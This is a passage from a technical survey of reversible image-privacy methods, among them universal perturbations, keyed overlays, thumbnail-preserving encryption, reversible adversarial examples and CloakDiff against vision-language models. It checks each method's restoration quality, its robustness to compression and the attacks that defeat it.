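x′ = ½ · tanh(arctanh(2x − 1) + β · δ) + ½

where β sets the strength. Rajabi and colleagues learned the pattern at β = 1, and an owner can turn it up later without any retraining.

The arctanh step keeps every result between black (0) and white (255). If the software added 100 levels directly to a pixel of 200, it would get 300, cut it to 255, and lose the original value. UEP in effect takes the ratio between the pixel's value and its distance from white, here 200 to 55, or 3.64, and multiplies it by e^(2βδ). If this factor is 6, the ratio becomes 21.8 and the pixel becomes 244. To restore the pixel, the software divides the ratio by 6 and gets 201, which is one level off because 244 was rounded.

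The 1,000 restored photographs had an average SSIM of 0.99, so the loss is practically invisible. Learning the pattern took about 13 hours on a desktop with a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, nearly all of it spent searching for δ. The owner does this once and stores one pattern, which also serves as the key.

### k-RTIO: overlays regenerated from a key

The second scheme, k-Randomized Transparent Image Overlays, involves no training. It blends each photograph with a translucent mix of other pictures. Face recognisers of the time used patterns among neighbouring pixels. The overlay disrupts these patterns, but a person can still see the face behind it.

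The owner keeps a secret 128-bit key and a small set of overlay pictures. Rajabi and colleagues used 30 from the internet, none with faces. For each photograph, the software works as follows:

1. It feeds the key and the photograph's identifier, such as its filename, into the standard cipher AES, and uses the output to pick *k* overlay pictures, typically three or four.
2. It cuts each chosen picture into *b* blocks and shuffles them in an order that also comes from AES.
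3. It averages the *k* shuffled pictures into one overlay and blends this with the photograph.

If *m* is the value of the averaged overlay at a given pixel, protection and restoration are

protected = α · original + (1 − α) · m

original = (protected − (1 − α) · m) / α

Blending a pixel of 200 with an overlay value of 90 at α = 0.45 gives 0.45 × 200 + 0.55 × 90 = 139.5, which the file stores as 140. The owner's software regenerates the overlay from the key, subtracts 49.5 and divides by 0.45, which gives 201.1.

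Rounding moved the stored value by half a level, and the division enlarged this to 1.1 levels, the most that rounding to the nearest level can cause at this α. Compression errors should also grow by a factor of 2.2, although Rajabi and colleagues don't report testing restoration after a host had recompressed the pictures. If JPEG moved the stored pixel by 5 levels, the restored one would be off by about 11. Over a whole picture, enlarging the errors by this factor would lower PSNR by about 7 dB. A lower α hides the face better but increases this loss.

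The SSIM of restored pictures averaged 0.96 and varied much more than under UEP. Rajabi and colleagues attribute the loss to rounding and to the fact that k-RTIO covers the whole picture rather than just the face. Rounding can't be the full explanation, because errors of about one level would leave SSIM near 0.99 even in a featureless area, where they lower it most. Resizing or the file format may have contributed.

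To show that a host could not guess the overlay, Rajabi and colleagues count the possibilities for a set of ten pictures, with *k* = 4 and 12 blocks, and get 7.3 × 10³¹. Their formula for choosing four pictures out of ten is wrong. There are 210 ways to choose the pictures and 12! ways to shuffle the blocks in each one, so the total is 210 × (12!)⁴, or about 1.1 × 10³⁷.

Even the corrected figure overstates the difficulty. A host that knew the ten pictures could work on one block position at a time, trying only 210 × 12⁴ (about 4.4 million) possible overlays for each. With 30 pictures, *k* = 3 and 8-pixel blocks on a picture 224 pixels square, there would be about two trillion for each position. The host would still have to identify the right overlay, perhaps by checking how smoothly the uncovered block joined its neighbours. Rajabi and colleagues acknowledged that the overlays' structure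 might help an attacker, but knew of no efficient way to automate this.

### Finding a face and naming it

A face detector determines whether a picture contains a face and where it is, while a face recogniser identifies the person. Rajabi and colleagues tested both on FaceScrub photographs, using two commercial services, Google's Vision API and Clarifai, and a 2015 network by Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman that they call DeepFace (it is not Facebook's system of that name). The table gives the percentage of faces detected or correctly identified. The k-RTIO column includes only pictures in which the same service or network had detected or identified the face correctly before protection.

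| Recogniser and task | Unprotected | UEP | k-RTIO, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, detection | 98.8 | 30 or less at β = 5 | under 35 at α ≤ 0.5, blocks under 10 pixels |
| Clarifai, detection | over 99 | 98 at β = 5 | over 80 in cases where recognition failed |
| Clarifai, recognition | 87.25 | 37 at β = 2, under 6 at β = 3 | under 7 at α ≤ 0.45, small blocks |
| DeepFace, detection | 100 | under 20 at β ≥ 3 | low for small blocks, no figure given |
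| DeepFace, recognition | 97.28 | under 20 at β ≥ 3 | 15 or less at α ≤ 0.5, blocks of 4 or 8 pixels |

The unprotected figures come from the UEP tests, which used cropped faces. In the k-RTIO tests, which used uncropped photographs, Google found a face in fewer than 40% before protection, and Clarifai named about 82%.

Both schemes worked much better against face recognition than against face detection. Under the strongest UEP setting, Clarifai could no longer identify the faces but still found nearly all of them. A host using such a detector can tell which pictures contain people and where the faces are, so it can crop the faces and try to repair them.

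With k-RTIO, more overlays give less protection. When the software averages many pictures, the result resembles random noise, and recognisers can still work despite it. Small blocks seemed to leave the photograph clearer to people while still preventing recognition. Rajabi and colleagues recommend three overlays, α = 0.45 and small blocks.

That recommendation rests partly on their own impression of the pictures, because they ran no user study of readability. They chose β = 3 for UEP in the same way. The faces in their examples look recognisable at that setting, but it is unknown whether people would enjoy an album of such pictures or could tell two cousins apart in them.

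The recognisers also date from 2020 or earlier, and none had been trained on protected pictures. UEP leaves everything outside the face untouched, so it would not hide a street sign or a school uniform from a vision-language model. k-RTIO covers the whole photograph, but if people can still read the sign through the overlay, a current model may be able to read it too.

### Removing the pattern, and learning to see past the overlay

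UEP's economy is also its weakness, since the host sees many pictures that carry the same pattern. At each pixel position, it can take the median value across several protected faces. The faces differ and blend into a vague average, while the pattern is always the same and shows through. The host then makes a negative of this median image and mixes it into each protected picture:

repaired = λ · protected + (1 − λ) · (1 − median)

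The result is close enough to the original for a recogniser to identify the face. Rajabi and colleagues tested this on 200 pictures. Clarifai identified fewer than 6% of the faces before the repair, about 60% when the repair used the median of five protected images, and about 70% when it used ten. If the host could tell when it had the right name, and so choose the best λ for each picture, 35 images were enough to reach 80.5%, close to Clarifai's 87.25% on unprotected faces.

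This attack needs no key, labelled pictures or training. UEP therefore fails the second half of the recoverability requirement, which is that the host cannot weaken the perturbation. Rajabi and colleagues suggest using several independent patterns, but each one takes about 12 hours to learn. If the owner of 700 pictures used a new pattern for every five, learning the patterns would take about 70 days, and the five-picture attack would still apply to each group.

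The median attack doesn't work on k-RTIO, which gives every photograph a different overlay. Rajabi and colleagues had already shown that if several photographs share an overlay, a standard signal-processing technique called blind signal separation can recover recognisable pictures from them. The technique failed once the software had shuffled the blocks. Ordinary filters, including blurring and conversion to greyscale, did not help DeepFace much either.

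A recogniser retrained on protected pictures did better. Rajabi and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 categories, instead of faces. They trained a network on 100,000 ordinary pictures, then retrained it with 100,000 k-RTIO pictures added. The retrained network correctly classified 68.5% of ordinary test pictures and 32.1% of protected ones, averaged over α values of 0.45 and 0.5 and block sizes from 4 to 64 pixels. At α = 0.4, its accuracy on protected pictures stayed below about 30%.

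Guessing among 200 categories would be right 0.5% of the time. The network was right 64 times as often, and its accuracy was nearly half of what it achieved on ordinary pictures. Rajabi and colleagues regard this as a modest improvement for the attacker. The test favoured the attacker in one way, because the training and test pictures used the same set of overlays, as if the host had obtained the owner's set.

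Rajabi and colleagues also argue that retraining on this scale would cost too much for very large collections. That seems a weak defence against a company that already trains recognisers on millions of pictures and could apply k-RTIO to those pictures with its own random keys. We cannot tell from the TinyImageNet figure how many faces such a recogniser would identify. Rajabi and colleagues also did not train a restoration model to remove the overlay, as an attacker might.

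They acknowledge that perturbation schemes, unlike encryption, do not yet offer provable guarantees, and that it is hard to quantify how much a protected image reveals when people must be able to recognise what it shows.

### Thumbnail-preserving encryption

Four of the same researchers had already worked on thumbnail-preserving encryption, which makes the leak measurable. *Thumbnail Preserving Encryption for JPEG* (Wright and Feng, 2015) proposed encrypting a photograph in a way that preserves a small preview but hides finer detail. *Approximate Thumbnail Preserving Encryption* (Marohn, Wright and colleagues, 2017) presented three schemes in which the encrypted picture's thumbnail only resembles the original's. Tajik and colleagues then developed what they call ideal thumbnail-preserving encryption, which makes the two thumbnails identical.

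This method offers mainly recovery with a key, since only the coarse thumbnail stays readable.

The definition divides the image into blocks of *b* by *b* pixels. In every block and colour channel, the encrypted pixel values must have the same total as the original ones. To anyone without the key, the encrypted image must be indistinguishable from one picked at random from all images with those totals. It therefore reveals only the block averages, which is the same information as a mosaic of the photograph.

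The cipher achieves this by working on two pixels at a time. Suppose their values are 200 and 90. There are 221 pairs of values between 0 and 255 that add up to the same sum, 290, and the key determines which one replaces the original pair, perhaps 61 and 229. After replacing every pair in a block, the software shuffles the block's pixels and starts again with new pairs. Neither step changes the block's total, and the key holder can reverse both exactly.

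The proof of security applies only once the software has repeated these steps for enough rounds to mix the block thoroughly. Tajik and colleagues could not calculate how many rounds this takes for blocks of a useful size. The calculation needs a table of the probabilities of moving between all arrangements of a block with the same total, and a 16-by-16 block can have about e¹⁴¹² of these, a number with more than 600 digits. They could calculate it only for blocks of four or six pixels with fewer brightness levels. If larger blocks behave similarly, about 1,000 rounds would be enough for a 32-by-32 block. The definition of security specifies exactly what leaks, but the number of rounds needed to meet it is extrapolated from these small blocks.

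With a thousand rounds, the browser plug-in for Google Photos took about 280 seconds to encrypt a one-megapixel image and about as long to decrypt it. At that rate, a 12-megapixel phone photograph would take nearly an hour each way, though processing blocks in parallel would help. By comparison, k-RTIO's shuffling takes a fraction of a millisecond.

Lossy compression is a more serious obstacle. A small error in a k-RTIO image should produce a somewhat larger error in the restored one. In thumbnail-preserving encryption, however, changing a pixel's value by one level can alter a pair's sum. The software then looks up the wrong list of pairs and returns unrelated values in round after round of decryption. Tajik and colleagues' method therefore requires a host that keeps the file intact. They suggest adapting it to JPEG coefficients but leave that for later work.

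They tested whether people could use the thumbnails. To imitate a familiar album, they recruited 200 viewers of the television series *Friends* and showed them stills reduced to the largest size at which Google's Cloud Vision recognised nothing useful, between 42 and 64 pixels wide. Another 100 people saw the full pictures. Participants who saw thumbnails correctly named the characters in portraits 78% of the time, compared with 87% for those who saw the full pictures. When asked to pick the scene that fitted a description, the thumbnail group scored 83% and the full-picture group 88%.

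Google failed on these thumbnails, but a retrained recogniser like McPherson and colleagues' might still succeed. More recent networks go further and fill in the missing detail.

In *A Blind Decryption Model for Thumbnail-Preserving Encryption*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a laptop to train such a network on 8,000 pairs of original and encrypted faces. To decrypt a picture, the software needs the key and the picture's filename or date, and they intend the network for owners who have lost the filename or date. Because the network doesn't use the key, it would work just as well for an attacker trying to restore the pictures.

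When faces 128 pixels across were encrypted in 8-pixel blocks with Tajik and colleagues' method, the restored pictures had a PSNR of 23.5 dB (an error of about 17 grey levels) and an SSIM of 0.826. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of restored and original faces averaged 0.61. Whether that counts as a match depends on the face matcher's threshold. The similarity rose to 0.95 at the same block size with HF-TPE, an approximate scheme that preserves more of the picture's structure.

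The gap between 0.61 and 0.95 shows how much can leak when a scheme reveals more than its block averages. The result for the exact method is consistent with its proof. If the encryption mixed each block thoroughly, the network had only a thumbnail of 16 by 16 squares and filled in the rest from what it had learned about faces in general. McPherson and colleagues' network had identified more than half of the celebrities from slightly coarser mosaics. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Disclosure Risk of Thumbnail-Preserving Encryption*, also used a trained network to recover images from the exposed thumbnails, and concluded that the method's privacy risk is "significantly underestimated".

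Even with a proof of what leaks, the owner still has to judge whether it is too much. As with any mosaic, that depends on how many blocks cover a face. In a group photograph with 50-pixel blocks, a face 150 pixels wide becomes three squares across, which is probably safe. In a close-up with the same block size, a face 800 pixels wide becomes 16 squares across, as many as Zhu and colleagues' network had. Tajik and colleagues chose their thumbnail sizes by trial and error against one Google service, and left open how an owner should choose.

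## Reversible adversarial examples

To restore a photograph, the owner needs a stored pattern if it was altered with UEP, or a key and a set of overlay pictures if it was altered with k-RTIO. In *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed keeping most of what restoration needs inside the photograph. Their obfuscator adds an adversarial perturbation, encrypts a record of it, and hides the record in the same image. They call the result a *reversible adversarial example*. An authorised program can extract and decrypt the record, then subtract the perturbation.

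Anyone can see what a reversible adversarial example shows, though it may look slightly noisy, and whoever holds the key can restore the original exactly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted owners to be able to choose which software may recognise their pictures, so that one photo service could identify Alice while every other service misidentified her as Bob.

### Hiding the record in the picture

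Reversible data hiding stores a message in an image so that both the message and the original image can be recovered exactly. Most other ways of hiding a message permanently overwrite part of the image. One reversible method, histogram shifting, finds the most common pixel value, *a*, and lowers every value below *a* by one, so that no pixel has the value *a* − 1. It then stores one bit in each pixel equal to *a*, leaving the pixel unchanged for a 0 and lowering it to *a* − 1 for a 1.

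In a made-up row of eight pixels, the software shifts each pair of neighbours up or down by two levels to fool the classifier. It records an upward shift as 1 and a downward shift as 0, so the record is 1, 0, 1, 1. The most common value after the shifts is 120.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 116 | 118 | 123 | 122 | 117 | 118 | 121 | 118 |
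| Shift | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Perturbed | 118 | 120 | 121 | 120 | 119 | 120 | 123 | 120 |
| Bit stored | | 1 | | 0 | | 1 | | 1 |
| Protected | 117 | 119 | 121 | 120 | 118 | 119 | 123 | 119 |

The authorised program reads each 119 as a 1 and each 120 as a 0, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1. It adds one to every value of 119 or less to restore the perturbed row, and then reverses the shifts. It also needs the value of *a*, 120, which the obfuscator hides in a few reserved pixels.

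In the full scheme, the obfuscator encrypts the record with the authorised program's public key before hiding it, and only the matching private key can decrypt it. An attacker who knows the method can extract the hidden bits, but is left with a perturbed picture and an unreadable record. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used the standard RSA cipher. They note that other kinds of encryption could let anyone who meets a stated policy decrypt the record, or allow decryption only after a chosen date.

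### Why the record limits the perturbation

The row in the example had four pixels at 120, so it could store four bits, but the record would have needed eight if each pixel had moved independently. Real photographs also have too little room for such a record. With a more efficient version of the technique, Liu, Zhang and colleagues could hide about one bit per colour value on average, or about 270,000 bits in a picture 299 pixels square. Recording a perturbation that can move each value by up to 8 levels in either direction takes about 4 bits per value, or more than a million bits for the same picture.

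Giving neighbouring pixels the same shift made the record small enough to fit. With a limit of 8 levels, each tile of 2 by 2 pixels shares one shift, which cuts the record to a quarter. A limit of 16 levels needs 5 bits per shift, so each tile must contain five pixels. A stronger perturbation therefore has to be coarser, which means it cannot match the classifier's gradient at each pixel.

The table shows how much this weakened the attacks, measured by the percentage of ImageNet photographs that a classifier got wrong, counting only those it had classified correctly before. The obfuscator computed every perturbation against Inception-v3, so the Inception-v4 columns are a black-box test. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, BIM takes many small ones, and C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. FGSM and BIM could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

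| Method | Inception-v3, ordinary | Inception-v3, reversible | Inception-v4, ordinary | Inception-v4, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.82 | 79.87 | 53.25 | 48.28 |
| BIM, averaged over tiles afterwards | 97.83 | 83.61 | 40.72 | 27.34 |
| BIM, computed for tiles from the start | 97.83 | 94.67 | 40.72 | 35.31 |
| C&W, averaged over tiles afterwards | 99.68 | 95.45 | 2.33 | 1.12 |

FGSM needs no tiles because it changes every value by the same amount, so the record stores only the direction of each change. For BIM, computing one shift per tile from the start restored most of the success rate lost to averaging. Reversibility then reduced the success rate by only about 3 percentage points on the known classifier and 5 on the unknown one. Poor transfer between classifiers is a larger problem, since even the ordinary BIM perturbation fooled Inception-v4 only 41% of the time.

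Exact recovery also depends on the host leaving every pixel unchanged. JPEG compression routinely changes pixel values by more than one level. In the example, a change from 119 to 120 turns a 1 into a 0, and the restored pair would then be 4 levels too bright. The damage is much worse if the record is encrypted, because one wrong bit garbles a whole block of the cipher's output.

Later designs changed what data they hide or where they hide it. Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Reversible Adversarial Attack Based on Reversible Image Transformation*, noted that the existing technique distorted pictures badly and failed to restore them when perturbations became strong. They transformed the original to look like its adversarial version, and hid the instructions for reversing the transformation instead of a list of pixel shifts. *Efficient and Transferable Reversible Adversarial Attacks* (2025) perturbs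 only a picture's brightness and hides the record of the changes in its colour channels, so the record doesn't overwrite the perturbation.

### DP-TRAE: a smaller record and a stronger attack

Du, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DP-TRAE*, shrank the record without using tiles. Their obfuscator applies the same shift to all three colours of a pixel and allows only five shifts, which are −8, −4, 0, +4 and +8 under their limit of 8 levels. Recording the shift takes about 2.3 bits per pixel, or less than 0.8 bits per colour value, compared with 4 bits under the earlier scheme. Huffman coding, which gives the most common shifts the shortest codes, reduces the record further.

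The obfuscator finds the shifts in two phases. First, it computes gradients on known classifiers and takes double-sized steps at the pixels where the gradient is largest. It does this for half of the pixels in the first of ten rounds and 5% in the last, because exploiting one model's weaknesses too heavily makes the perturbation less likely to work on others. In the second phase, it shifts a random block of pixels, sends the picture to the target to get its probabilities, and undoes the shift if the correct label has become more likely. It records which blocks helped most, and every fifth round it tries a larger area around the best one.

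Du and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 as the known classifiers. With the first phase alone, the perturbation fooled DenseNet-121, an unknown classifier, on 87.6% of the pictures, versus 34.8% for Liu, Zhang and colleagues' method. Queries to DenseNet-121 raised this to 99.0% but did not help against other classifiers. The finished pictures fooled ResNet-34 80.9% of the time, slightly less than before the queries, and AlexNet and MobileNet-v3 only 42 to 43% of the time. The method succeeded on 46 of 50 pictures against Baidu's commercial object recognition service.

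A parent can't use the second phase, because it would require querying Google's face matcher for its probabilities a thousand times per photograph. So the relevant figures are those for classifiers that the software never queried, and all of those figures concern objects, not faces.

The perturbation is also fairly strong. Protected pictures had a PSNR of 31.10 dB, an error of about 7 grey levels, and an SSIM of 0.82. Restored pictures reached 48.94 dB. Du and colleagues call this lossless and report a recovery rate of 100%, but that rate means only that the classifier recognised every restored picture. Truly lossless restoration would give an infinite PSNR. The remaining error is about one grey level, too small for a family to notice. It probably arises because the software writes the record into the least significant bits of the pixel values and doesn't keep the bits it overwrites.

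After JPEG compression, 82.3% of the protected pictures still fooled the classifier, and 54.5% did after random resizing and padding. Du and colleagues did not test whether the record needed to remove the perturbation also survives. JPEG would almost certainly destroy it, because it is stored in the least significant bits, which are among the first things that compression changes. A family that downloaded its pictures from a platform that recompresses them could therefore be unable to remove the perturbation.

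Encrypting the record is optional, so whoever sets up the system decides whether restoration needs a secret. Without encryption, anyone who knows the method, including the platform, can read the record and remove the perturbation.

### A secret input in place of a hidden record

*RAEncoder* (Xing, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is designed to protect whole datasets from people who would train on them without permission. A network turns a secret array of random numbers, the signature noise, into one perturbation, which the software adds to every picture in the dataset. An authorised user feeds the same signature into the network, gets the same perturbation, and subtracts it, so no recovery data has to be hidden in the pictures. Xing and colleagues report exact restoration. Protected ImageNet pictures had a PSNR of 30.26 dB.

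At first, the network produced nearly the same perturbation when Xing and colleagues fed it random noise instead of the signature that serves as its key. An attacker who had the network but not the signature could therefore restore the pictures by subtracting this perturbation. They fixed this by adding a training term that pushes the output towards zero for any input except the signature. After that, subtracting the output for random noise no longer restored the pictures.

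This attack was weak, because the attacker doesn't need the network. Every picture carries the same perturbation, so the median attack that exposed UEP's pattern might work here too. The scenes in a dataset vary more than cropped faces, but a dataset has thousands of them to average.

### Coupling layers

Another way to avoid a list of shifts is to train a second network to remove what the first one added, though this restores the picture only approximately. In Xing and colleagues' comparison, pictures restored by one such system, SRAE, had a PSNR of 38.67 dB on ImageNet. Invertible networks are designed so that their inverse can be calculated algebraically instead of learned. *IDEAW* (2024), a paper on audio watermarking, traces them to NICE, a 2015 design by Dinh and colleagues.

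An invertible network consists of coupling layers. Each layer takes two inputs and changes one at a time, always using the other as a guide. In the version given by *Robust Image Self-Recovery against Tampering using Watermark Generation with Pixel Shuffling* (2025), inputs x₁ and x₂ become outputs y₁ and y₂:

y₁ = x₁ + φ(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ · s(y₁) + η(y₁)

Here φ, s and η are ordinary neural networks, except that s ends in an exponential, which keeps it above zero. The inverse runs the steps backwards:

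x₂ = (y₂ − η(y₁)) / s(y₁)

x₁ = y₁ − φ(x₂)

The three networks always run forwards, so nobody has to invert them. A numerical example can replace them with simple rules: φ squares its input and divides by 1,000, s always gives 1.5, and η divides its input by 5. Squaring is not reversible, since 60 and −60 give the same result. The example starts with x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 60.

- Forward: y₁ = 100 + 3.6 = 103.6, and y₂ = 60 × 1.5 + 20.72 = 110.72.
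- Inverse: x₂ = (110.72 − 20.72) / 1.5 = 60, and x₁ = 103.6 − 3.6 = 100.

A real network applies this to whole images and stacks several layers, and training adjusts φ, s and η. The inverse stays exact however training changes them, as long as it receives both outputs unchanged.

### Rounding, compression and missing outputs

An image file stores whole numbers, so 103.6 becomes 104 and 110.72 becomes 111. The inverse then gives x₂ = (111 − 20.8) / 1.5 = 60.13 and x₁ = 104 − 3.62 = 100.38. These round to the right values, but the errors can grow over many layers. JPEG compression has the same effect, but the errors are larger.

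Losing an output does much more damage. To hide one photograph inside another, the owner gives the network a cover image as x₁ and the photograph to hide as x₂. The owner publishes y₁, which should look like the cover, and discards y₂. But *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) notes that only the two outputs together contain everything that was in the two inputs. At restoration, the software has to substitute something for y₂. If it uses 100 in the example, it recovers the hidden value as 52.8 instead of 60.

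Training reduces this problem by moving the hidden photograph into y₁ and leaving as little as possible in y₂. The software can then use random numbers for y₂ and still recover a good picture, although the inversion is no longer exact. *Tackling Ill-posedness of Reversible Image Conversion with Well-posed Invertible Network* (2025) attributes the remaining errors to these random numbers, and *FIIH* (2024) found differences between original photographs and the versions restored by HiNet, a widely used network for hiding images.

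Some loss is normally unavoidable. HiNet's published images have a PSNR of about 46 dB against the cover, an error of 1.3 grey levels. Differences that small can carry at most about 2.4 bits per colour value, and lossless compression of a photograph usually needs more than that. The inverse network also amplifies rounding and compression errors as it turns these faint differences back into a full picture.

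### RevINN: one image in, one image out

*RevINN* (CVPR 2026) makes a photograph adversarial and reversible in a single step, by rearranging information that the photograph already contains. Earlier methods first made an adversarial example and then embedded a record in it, which weakened the perturbation and degraded the picture. RevINN doesn't embed a record, so it doesn't have to discard any information.

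The network first applies a wavelet transform, which splits the picture into four smaller images, one holding the broad shapes and the other three holding fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. One module exchanges information between the broad shapes and the detail, and another mixes the three kinds of detail. Reversing the wavelet transform then gives the protected image. Each step is invertible, and the output has as many numbers as the input, so nothing corresponds to the missing y₂. The network is trained to make the classifier mislabel the protected image and label the restored one correctly, while keeping both images close to the original.

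The table gives results for four vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, and for RAE-YUV, an earlier method that hides a record in the colour channels.

| Classifier | RevINN, % fooled | RevINN, PSNR | RAE-YUV, % fooled | RAE-YUV, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.7 | 51.38 | 86.4 | 41.04 |
| Swin-T | 99.0 | 50.62 | 86.5 | 42.09 |
| CaiT-S | 82.9 | 51.43 | 84.2 | 41.50 |
| Visformer-S | 96.3 | 50.08 | 84.8 | 41.84 |

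At 51 dB the protected picture differs from the original by about 0.7 grey levels, too little to see. RevINN fools these classifiers about as often as RAE-YUV, or more often, with roughly a third of the pixel error. It is trained using the classifier it attacks, so these are probably white-box results, and they don't show how well the pictures would fool a platform's unknown recogniser.

The inverse is exact in theory, but rounding to whole numbers introduces an error of about 0.3 levels, nearly half the size of the perturbation. *RevINN* accordingly describes the restored frequency components as closely matching the originals rather than identical to them. JPEG compression would typically change the pixels by more than the perturbation does, so it could weaken both the protection and the restoration.

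The restoration process runs the network backwards, with the protected image as its only input. It uses no key, so an authorised user differs from anyone else only in having the network.

### CloakDiff: protection against vision-language models

The systems described so far make a classifier pick the wrong label. A vision-language model can describe a whole scene, so one wrong label doesn't hide much. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CloakDiff for this problem. In the paper's example, someone posts a picture of a room to ask for decorating advice, and a model infers from a poster and a guitar that the owner is in his twenties.

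CloakDiff doesn't add noise to the pixels. It re-creates the photograph with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from a noisy version of a picture and removes the noise step by step. At each of 20 steps, CloakDiff adjusts the result in three ways:

- It moves the picture's embedding towards that of an unrelated target image. The embedding comes from CLIP, a public model that represents pictures and text in the same space.
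- It changes the generator's cross-attention maps, which link words in a caption to parts of the picture.
- It holds the self-attention maps, which govern the layout, close to those of the original.

The result looks much like the original, but because the generator has redrawn it, the changes can't be recorded as a simple list of shifts. CloakDiff therefore uses HiNet's design to hide the whole original photograph inside the edited one. People can view the protected picture directly, and the network can recover a close copy of the original from it. *Black-box reversible adversarial examples with invertible neural network*, by Huang, Huang and colleagues, had already used invertible neural networks for reversible adversarial examples, although Lu and colleagues say that no earlier work had.

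Lu and colleagues asked nine vision-language models to describe the original and protected pictures, then measured how similar the descriptions were. They used SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention. For Qwen2.5-VL, the similarity was 43 out of 100 with CloakDiff and 73 with DP-RAE, the predecessor of DP-TRAE, so perturbations designed for classifiers left most of the description intact. CloakDiff's scores ranged from 15 for UniDiffuser to 45 for BLIP.

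A more direct test had three models infer five personal attributes from photographs. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after protection.

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.42 → 0.28 | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.28 → 0.14 |
| Income | 0.34 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.18 → 0.06 |
| Education | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.43 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.13 |
| Occupation | 0.39 → 0.18 | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.19 |
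| Marital status | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.18 → 0.19 |

The average fell about 41%, from 0.31 to 0.19 (Lu and colleagues give 45%). That is useful but far from concealment, since Qwen2.5-VL still got more than a third of the education levels right. The scores for sex are odd because every model did worse than a coin toss on unprotected pictures. Presumably the models often declined to answer, so some of the drop may reflect more refusals rather than wrong guesses.

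The newest models tested were the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. Lu and colleagues did not test commercial systems like those that located ordinary photographs to within a kilometre, or a model retrained on protected pictures. They tried four kinds of preprocessing that an attacker might use to clean up a picture, including compression and a diffusion model that removes perturbations, and found only marginal effects on BLIP and LLaVA. Protecting a picture took 19 seconds, or almost four hours for an album of 700.

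### How good is CloakDiff's restoration?

Lu and colleagues report that restored pictures reach 44.37 dB, an error of about 1.5 grey levels. After saving the protected picture in common file formats, they got these results:

| Protected picture saved as | PSNR of restored picture | Error in grey levels | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 44.37 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| PNG | 36.35 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
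| WebP | 36.35 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| JPEG | 30.29 | 7.8 | 0.83 |

PNG compression is lossless, so it should not have caused the 8 dB drop. The most plausible explanation is that the figure for no compression comes from the network's unrounded output, which was rounded to 8 bits when saved as a PNG. Any real image file needs this rounding, so an owner whose host keeps files intact can realistically expect about 36 dB. That is a good copy, but not the "lossless recovery" claimed in the abstract.

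The JPEG result is hard to interpret because the protected picture already looks like the original, so part of the 30 dB may come from that resemblance rather than from the hidden copy. Lu and colleagues don't give the protected picture's own PSNR, which would show how much restoration improves on leaving the picture alone. They measure its closeness to the original with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to imitate human judgement, and CloakDiff scored better on it than the other attacks they tried. They also did not test restoration after resizing, although platforms routinely resize pictures.

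### What stops someone who has the recovery network

Lu and colleagues required CloakDiff to let the user restore the original from the protected image alone, "without any auxiliary information", so anyone who runs the network backwards on that image also gets the original.

Invertible networks are easier to exploit than separate networks, because the same network, with the same parameters, both obfuscates and restores pictures. A photo app that protects pictures on the phone has to contain this network, and anyone who extracts it can restore every user's pictures. RevINN has the same weakness. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' scheme, an attacker with all of the software would still need the private key.

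The network could stay on a server instead. Lu and colleagues imagine a service provider that applies CloakDiff to the pictures its users upload. The provider would see every original, but CloakDiff may still help against outsiders who scrape the pictures later.

Keeping the hiding network private may not protect the hidden pictures. In *Your Secrets Are Showing*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of HiNet in the usual way and used its decoder on images from ten other hiding networks, none of which it had been trained on. The decoder recovered ghostly but often recognisable versions of the hidden pictures, with traces of the cover image. They then used a vision model to match each extracted image to its original among thousands of candidates. On photographs from the COCO collection, the top match was correct 65% of the time for the most exposed network, 31% for another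 invertible network, and less than 1% for the two most resistant. The 31% rose to 70% after they adjusted the training to favour fine detail, which is where most networks hide their pictures.

The extracted pictures had a PSNR of only 9 to 17 dB, so the attack makes hidden photographs recognizable but doesn't restore them accurately. The attacker needed no key, no access to the target network and no examples of its output. Liu, Yu and colleagues list CloakDiff among the privacy systems that rely on this kind of hiding, and their attack also exposed pictures hidden by another of these systems, AIRPNet. CloakDiff uses HiNet's architecture, so it's probably vulnerable too. Traces of the cover would also obscure the hidden photograph less than usual, because both show the same scene. However, those traces might carry some of the adversarial edit, so the attack would defeat the protection only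 if a vision-language model could read the extracted picture.

One way to add a key is to encrypt the original before hiding it, but decryption needs every bit to be right. Reversible data hiding can guarantee this on an untouched file, whereas HiNet returns pixel values that are off by a few levels. Shuffling the pixels with a key would tolerate such errors, but a shuffled photograph looks like noise and no longer resembles its cover, so it would be harder to hide and restore. Some face-replacement systems instead feed a password into the invertible network itself.

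## Faces replaced under a password

In 2020, Gu, Luo and colleagues proposed the face identity transformer in *Password-conditioned Anonymization and Deanonymization with Face Identity Transformers*. This network uses a password to replace the face in a photograph with a realistic one that belongs to no real person. The right password recovers the original face, and a wrong one produces another invented face. The researchers had in mind home security cameras that would store only the replaced faces, so that relatives with the password could see who was there but a hacker without it could not.

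The original face can be recovered only with the password. Without it, a grandmother looking at a photograph of her grandson sees a different child's face but the same jumper and sofa, because the network is designed to change only the face. Gu and colleagues leave the hiding of clothing and background to other tools, so a platform could still group these pictures by clothing.

### How one network both replaces and restores

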